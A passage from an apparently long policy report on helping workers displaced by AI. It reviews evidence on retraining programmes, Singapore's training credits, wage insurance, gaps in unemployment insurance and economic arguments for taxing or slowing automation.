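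The 27% figure also means that 73% changed occupation, and many must have done so without training, since so few participants received any. This weakens the premise that displaced workers lack the skills for other jobs, although the new jobs were often just as routine as the old ones. Both percentages are uncertain, because only about 1% of the records show an occupation both before and after the programme.

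The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hyman and colleagues measured the effect of training on people who received it, while the 27% and 45% describe all participants, most of whom received no training. Those percentages also have no comparison group, so they cannot show whether participants would have done worse without WIOA. The studies define a safer job differently, too. A customer service representative who becomes a truck driver moves away from work that language models can do, but the new job may be just as routine. Jacobs and Canedy used routine work as their measure because it was the main target of automation in the years they studied.

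Truck driving became the most common occupation among trainees in Jacobs and Canedy's data, with 16% of the total. Registered nurses and licensed practical nurses made up about 5% each, while the share in customer service fell. These are moves into less AI-exposed work, which Hyman and colleagues credit for most of the gains. However, automated vehicles could take over much of truck driving.

Training tied to an employer had some of the best results. About 71% of both apprentices and people on courses customised for an employer improved their score, compared with 61% of all trainees and 58% of participants without training. However, the average apprentice's score was no higher than that of other trainees, and employers choose their apprentices. Only 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24 involved apprenticeships. Only 47% of participants aged 60 to 64 improved their score, compared with 65% of those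 in their early twenties.

### Randomised trials of training

Trials that assign people to training at random avoid the problem that more capable or determined people may be more likely to enrol. The National JTPA Study, a trial of an earlier federal programme in the late 1980s, found modest earnings gains for adults, though not for young people. Jacobs and Canedy are therefore a little too harsh when they summarise the American trials as showing no statistically significant gains in employment or earnings.

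The Department of Labor later ran a large trial of the Workforce Investment Act, which preceded WIOA. The trial randomly offered job seekers basic services, basic services with individual help from staff, or both plus money for training. Individual help raised earnings, but the offer of training money added no measurable benefit in the first 30 months. Many people without the offer found other ways to pay for courses, so the trial tested the value of extra funding more than that of training. It also enrolled people between 2011 and 2013, when jobs were scarce. No randomized trial has tested the $3,000 return that Hyman and colleagues found for 2022–2024.

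Programmes designed with employers for a particular industry, such as information technology or health care, have done better. They choose industries with good vacancies, screen applicants, teach what local employers want, and help graduates find jobs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg, 2022) reviewed four randomised evaluations of such programmes. Participants' earnings rose by roughly a tenth to a third in the year after training, mostly because they got better-paid jobs, not because more of them worked.

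Many of these courses last only months, so effective retraining can be quick. But the programmes mostly serve low-wage workers, so their results may not carry over to experienced insurance clerks or accountants. The programmes are also small, and screening turns away many applicants. A much larger version would have to accept some of those people and find jobs for far more graduates.

### Workers who would find it hardest to move

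Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated how many exposed workers would struggle if they lost their jobs. They scored 356 occupations on four things:

- how much workers have in savings that they could quickly use;
- how similar their skills are to those that other occupations need, with more weight on large and growing occupations;
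- how many jobs there are per square mile where they live;
- how many of them are 55 or older, which lowers the score.

They put the four measures on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights, and ranked the occupations. An occupation that scores 75 has more capacity to adapt than the occupations of 75% of US workers.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million of them, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter for capacity. About 5 million of these work as general office clerks, secretaries and administrative assistants, or medical secretaries. In another version of the study, which covers 300 occupations, the number is 3.3 million rather than 6.1 million, so the count depends heavily on the data and method.

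Workers can score high without having skills they can use elsewhere. Exposure to AI has a correlation of 0.59 with savings but only 0.23 with transferable skills, so exposed workers score well partly because they can afford to search for longer. Manning and Aguirre cite limited evidence that savings lead to better-paid later jobs. The index also gives everyone in an occupation the same score. All financial analysts score 99, including recent graduates with student debt and little experience.

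Some clerical workers may have more time to retrain than their exposure to AI suggests. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI at work, compared with the 61% that exposure scores predict, according to the St. Louis Fed. It points to the sensitive records they handle to explain the gap. But low use among staff does little to protect their jobs, because a clinic could install an automated system to answer calls and book appointments without any secretary using it.

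If 3% of the 6.1 million workers retired each year, as in the earlier example, and every WIOA voucher went to one of the remaining workers, retirements and retraining could absorb a fall in demand of about 6% a year. If demand fell by 10%, more than 400,000 people would need to move in the first year, twice the number of vouchers. They would compete with one another for new jobs. Manning and Aguirre note that an influx of displaced clerical workers into child care could change conditions in that occupation too. The same could happen in nursing and truck driving, so the returns that about 200,000 trainees a year now earn may not hold for a programme several times larger.

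## Policies to expand training and to support those it cannot help

The IEEE committee wanted training to be open to people still in work, but most American programmes pay for courses only for people who have been laid off or have low incomes. A clerk who expects to lose a job in three years can get little help from them today. Singapore's system is closer to what the committee described.

### Singapore's training credits

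Singapore's SkillsFuture programme, which began in 2015, gives every citizen aged 25 or over a credit of 500 Singapore dollars (S$500) for approved courses, on top of subsidised fees. In 2024 the government added S$4,000 for citizens aged 40 or over, to spend on courses it considers more likely to lead to jobs.

For full-time students, lost wages are often a larger cost of retraining than fees. In 2025 Singapore therefore began paying an allowance to people aged 40 or over on selected full-time courses. It covers half of their previous average income, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to 24 months.

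More than half a million people took government-supported courses in Singapore in 2024, where the labour force includes roughly 2.5 million citizens and permanent residents. WIOA issues about 200,000 vouchers a year in the US, which has a labour force almost 70 times as large, although many of the Singaporean courses last only days. High take-up doesn't show that the courses led to better jobs. Every citizen over 25 gets the basic credit, so researchers have no obvious comparison group, but they could compare people just above and just below 40. Open access has also attracted fraud. In 2017 a criminal syndicate used false claims to take about S$40 million from the scheme.

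Opening courses to everyone may do little for the low-skilled workers the IEEE committee singled out. Across the OECD, low-skilled adults take part in training at less than half the rate of highly skilled adults. Employers don't fill the gap either. The Upjohn Institute's *Preparing workers for AI* cites a study in which 82% of workers said their organisations had not offered training on AI tools.

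### New training money in the United States

RAISE US, a nonprofit that started in June 2026, has more than $500 million for new forms of education and training (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Its founders are Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former Commerce Secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana. It is working first with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Bank of America. The group wants to connect schools more closely to employers and is exploring tax changes that would reward companies for keeping people employed. Raimondo told Boak that she had little hope of bold action by Congress in the next few years, but expected it to copy whatever worked in the states.

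The $500 million is about what WIOA vouchers cost in a single year, so the group can do more by finding out which training works than by paying for places. In 2026 Anthropic published a review of 56 randomised studies of job training, summarised by Work Shift, a newsletter on education and employment. The programmes took about six months and cost roughly $13,000 per person. On average they raised employment by 2 percentage points and earnings by $800 a year. At those averages, a participant would need about 16 years to earn back the cost, and $500 million would train fewer than 40,000 people.

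A few programmes built around particular industries raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. Attempts to copy them have often failed, partly because a provider needs years to build relationships with employers and learn which skills they want. Most trainees in the 56 studies were young or had low incomes. Skilled professionals might need years of retraining to regain their previous incomes, according to the review.

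Apprenticeships, which the review left out, can grow quickly with enough public money. France more than doubled its number of apprentices, to a million, in five years, according to a paper by Rachel Lipson, a policy researcher who advises RAISE US. The French government paid employers a large subsidy for each apprentice. Lipson notes that governments may pay for training that would have happened anyway. Training also cannot make up for a lack of entry-level jobs, though a subsidy for hiring beginners might create some.

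Skills are the centrepiece of the Trump administration's policy for jobs affected by AI, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). IYF's *Meeting the AI Workforce Challenge* (2025) reports that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for rapid retraining programmes, and that America's Talent Strategy followed a month later with plans for industry-led training. A law that Congress passed the same summer has a more direct effect than either plan. It extends Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, to job courses of 8 to 15 weeks from July 2026. To qualify, a course must show that at least 70% of its students finish and at least 70% find work. The grants fit the IEEE's emphasis on the low-skilled, but students still have to cover most of their living costs.

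### Wage insurance

Wage insurance covers part of the lost pay when a person who has lost a job takes a new one at a lower wage, whereas unemployment benefit stops once the person finds work. The United States has tried it on a small scale within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. Workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year could receive half the difference between their old and new wages, for up to two years and up to $10,000 in total.

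Suppose a machinist loses a $48,000 job and finds another at $36,000. Wage insurance pays half the $12,000 difference, or $6,000, in the first year and $4,000 in the second, when total payments reach the $10,000 limit. The machinist's income is therefore $42,000 in the first year, $40,000 in the second and $36,000 after that. Workers receive nothing from the scheme while they hold out for a better offer, which gives them a reason to return to work sooner.

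*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers who lost their jobs just after turning 50, who were eligible for wage insurance payments, with similar but slightly younger workers, who were not. The eligible workers were more likely to be in work soon after losing their jobs, and they earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The researchers estimated that the scheme paid for itself, since people who return to work sooner pay more tax and draw less in benefits.

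This evidence is stronger than that for most retraining, but it comes from a small scheme and from people around 50 who had lost jobs to trade. In a much larger scheme, subsidised workers might take jobs that others would have filled. A wage subsidy also doesn't help unemployed people whom nobody will hire. Payments end after two years, though the loss of earnings can last much longer.

Congress let the trade programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in 2022. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* includes a new federal wage insurance scheme, and Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes a related kind of protection for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The cost of wage insurance would depend on how many people claimed it and how far their pay fell. If the 400,000 vulnerable clerical workers in the earlier example each took a job paying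 $10,000 less, replacing half of the lost pay would cost $2 billion a year, or $4 billion once two years of claimants were drawing payments. That is eight times the cost of WIOA vouchers. Most of the money would go to women, who make up 86% of the exposed workers with the least capacity to adapt, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

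### Gaps in unemployment insurance

People need income while they look for a new job or train for one. *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* (Casselman, 2026) reported that most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks and that some federal aid for displaced workers has lapsed. Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. That total of $3,300 would not support someone through the year it usually takes to train as a licensed practical nurse.

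Unemployment insurance excludes gig workers, the self-employed and almost all people entering the labour market for the first time, according to Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington. Its paper *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that others qualify but do not apply, because the rules confuse them or the forms are too complicated.

### Targeted or sweeping action

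Proposals for filling these gaps differ over how much to do before the scale of displacement is clear. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favours targeted policies that can adapt, arguing that AI's effects will be uneven. *Getting to all-of-the-above*, also from Brookings, argues for a much broader mix that includes slowing some automation, steering employers and workers towards less vulnerable work, strengthening the safety net, and deeper changes such as a shorter working week or public ownership of some AI wealth. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss does not justify delay.

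Governments can act under uncertainty by writing larger measures into law now and having them start only if unemployment rises. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes proposals from Anthropic that follow this pattern. With unemployment around 5%, the company favours wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts that give everyone a share in AI's profits. At 10% it would add longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, and above historical peaks it would create new ways to redistribute income. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes a first tier of longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance for people whom AI displaces, and a second that guarantees an income if joblessness becomes widespread and lasting.

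Automatic triggers would matter most in a recession. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, published by AI Frontiers, cites research that up to 90% of automation-related job losses occur in a recession's first year. If Congress began designing a programme only after unemployment jumped, most of the displaced workers would probably lose their jobs before it opened. Equitable Growth (2026) also concluded from Trade Adjustment Assistance that aid should come quickly, match the scale of the disruption, let workers choose their own path and avoid complex approvals.

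Complex approvals are hard to avoid in any scheme reserved for people harmed by AI, because someone would have to decide whether AI caused each job loss. Economists with millions of payroll records cannot yet determine this even for whole occupations, and a young person who was never hired would have even less evidence. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for strengthening unemployment insurance for everyone instead. That seems better for income support, because a clerk needs the same help whether the employer bought software or lost a contract. It costs more, but the money would still help if AI displaces few people.

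Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, oppose any expansion of the safety net. They argue that past transition aid did little for workers and raised costs for society, and that expanding it now could leave millions idle. The training trials partly support them, since average gains were small. Their warning about idleness applies more to long unemployment benefits than to wage insurance, which pays only people who work.

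### The case for slowing automation

The IEEE committee took the pace of technological change as given and asked how training could keep up. Governments could also try to slow that pace. In the earlier example of declining occupations, if demand fell by 5% a year instead of 10%, the number of people who must change occupations in the first year would drop from 700,000 to 200,000. Slowing the change can therefore help as much as a large expansion of training, but it is worthwhile only if the benefits exceed the lost output.

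Economists have offered two reasons why firms might automate too quickly even by the standard of economic efficiency. The first, from Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation*, concerns the finances of displaced workers. In their model, these workers take a long time to move into new jobs and can borrow little against their future pay. Automation cuts their income immediately, while much of the gain in output comes later. A family cutting back on food and rent would give up a lot of later income for a little more now, but firms do not take this into account when deciding when to automate. Slower automation therefore improves welfare in the model, even if the government has no wish to redistribute income.

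Retraining weakens the argument for slowing automation if it gets people into new jobs sooner. An allowance like Singapore's also weakens it, by replacing some of the lost pay that people cannot borrow to cover. But the argument gets stronger if courses keep people out of work for longer without improving their prospects. In Beraja and Zorzi's calculations, slowing automation still brought important gains when the government also provided generous social insurance.

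Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that layoffs at one firm reduce sales across its industry, because workers spend part of their wages on the industry's products. The firm that automates keeps all the savings in labour costs but bears only its share of the lost sales.

In a hypothetical industry of ten equal firms, a worker costs $100 a day and AI does the same work for $30. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each displaced worker then has $70 a day less and spends $35 less on those products. The firm that automated the job saves $70 and loses $3.50 in sales, and its nine rivals together lose the other $31.50.

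If the cost of installing AI rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to automate to $100 a day for the hardest, each firm automates until that cost reaches $66.50, which is its saving minus its own lost sales. It therefore automates 66.5% of its jobs. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35%, and all of them would make more profit. Promising each other to stop at 35% would not work, because each firm would still gain by automating more, whatever the others did.

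If retraining helps displaced workers recover 70% of their pay instead of 30%, lost spending falls from $35 to $15 per job, and the best joint choice rises to 55%. Acting alone, each firm would automate 68.5%. Retraining closes more than half of the gap by making more automation worthwhile. It does not slow firms down. If workers recovered all of their pay, the gap would disappear, and if they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

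Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task removes the whole distortion. In the example, the tax would start at $31.50 a day and fall to $13.50 once retraining, which the tax could fund, had raised workers' recovery to 70%. A universal basic income would support people's spending but would not change what a firm gains from automating one more job. A tax on profits would not change the firm's decision either, because it takes the same percentage of profit at every level of automation.

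The argument depends heavily on what happens to the lost spending. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and output stays the same while prices fall until everything sells. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count losses in wages and profits but not customers' gains from lower prices. Money that leaves one industry may also create jobs in another. The distortion remains when the researchers allow for some spending by owners, changing wages and higher output, but they have not measured its size in any real industry. Beraja and Zorzi's case looks firmer, because displaced workers' earnings losses and limited savings are well documented.

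### Objections to slowing automation

A tax that slows automation also delays cheaper goods and services and the new jobs that higher spending can create. Germany's heavy use of robots did not reduce total employment, so rapid automation does not always cause the losses that would justify a tax. The right rate is also hard to know. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a government that underestimated how well workers recover would set the tax too high, and it should subsidize automation instead if most of those workers moved to better-paid jobs.

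Defining what to tax is even harder. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill from Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, that would tax AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The money would pay for jobs if AI caused mass unemployment. Tokens are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether anyone has lost a job. A nurse who uses AI to write up notes would generate taxable tokens, as would a company that replaces its call centre staff with AI. More efficient software could also do the call centre's work with fewer tokens, which would reduce the tax even though the same people had lost their jobs.

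According to Brookings, Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals in 2025, and lawmakers in New York have introduced bills to tax, or withhold subsidies from, companies that replace workers. A ban on replacing one profession is easier to define than a general tax, but it protects that profession even when AI could do the work better. A tax on replacing workers would miss firms that stop hiring beginners and new companies that never employed people for the task.

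Work can also move abroad. If an American insurer has to pay a tax to automate its claims office, a foreign contractor might automate the same work and sell the service to the insurer untaxed. The American workers would still lose their jobs, and the government would collect nothing for their retraining. In its June 2026 policy proposals, Anthropic describes a similar problem among companies, where a firm that slows down alone loses its market to rivals. Anthropic would support rules on the pace of displacement if job losses became severe, but it sells the technology and has an interest in delaying such rules. Taxing services by where customers buy them would reduce the incentive to move work abroad, but tax authorities would need to know how much of an imported service AI had produced.
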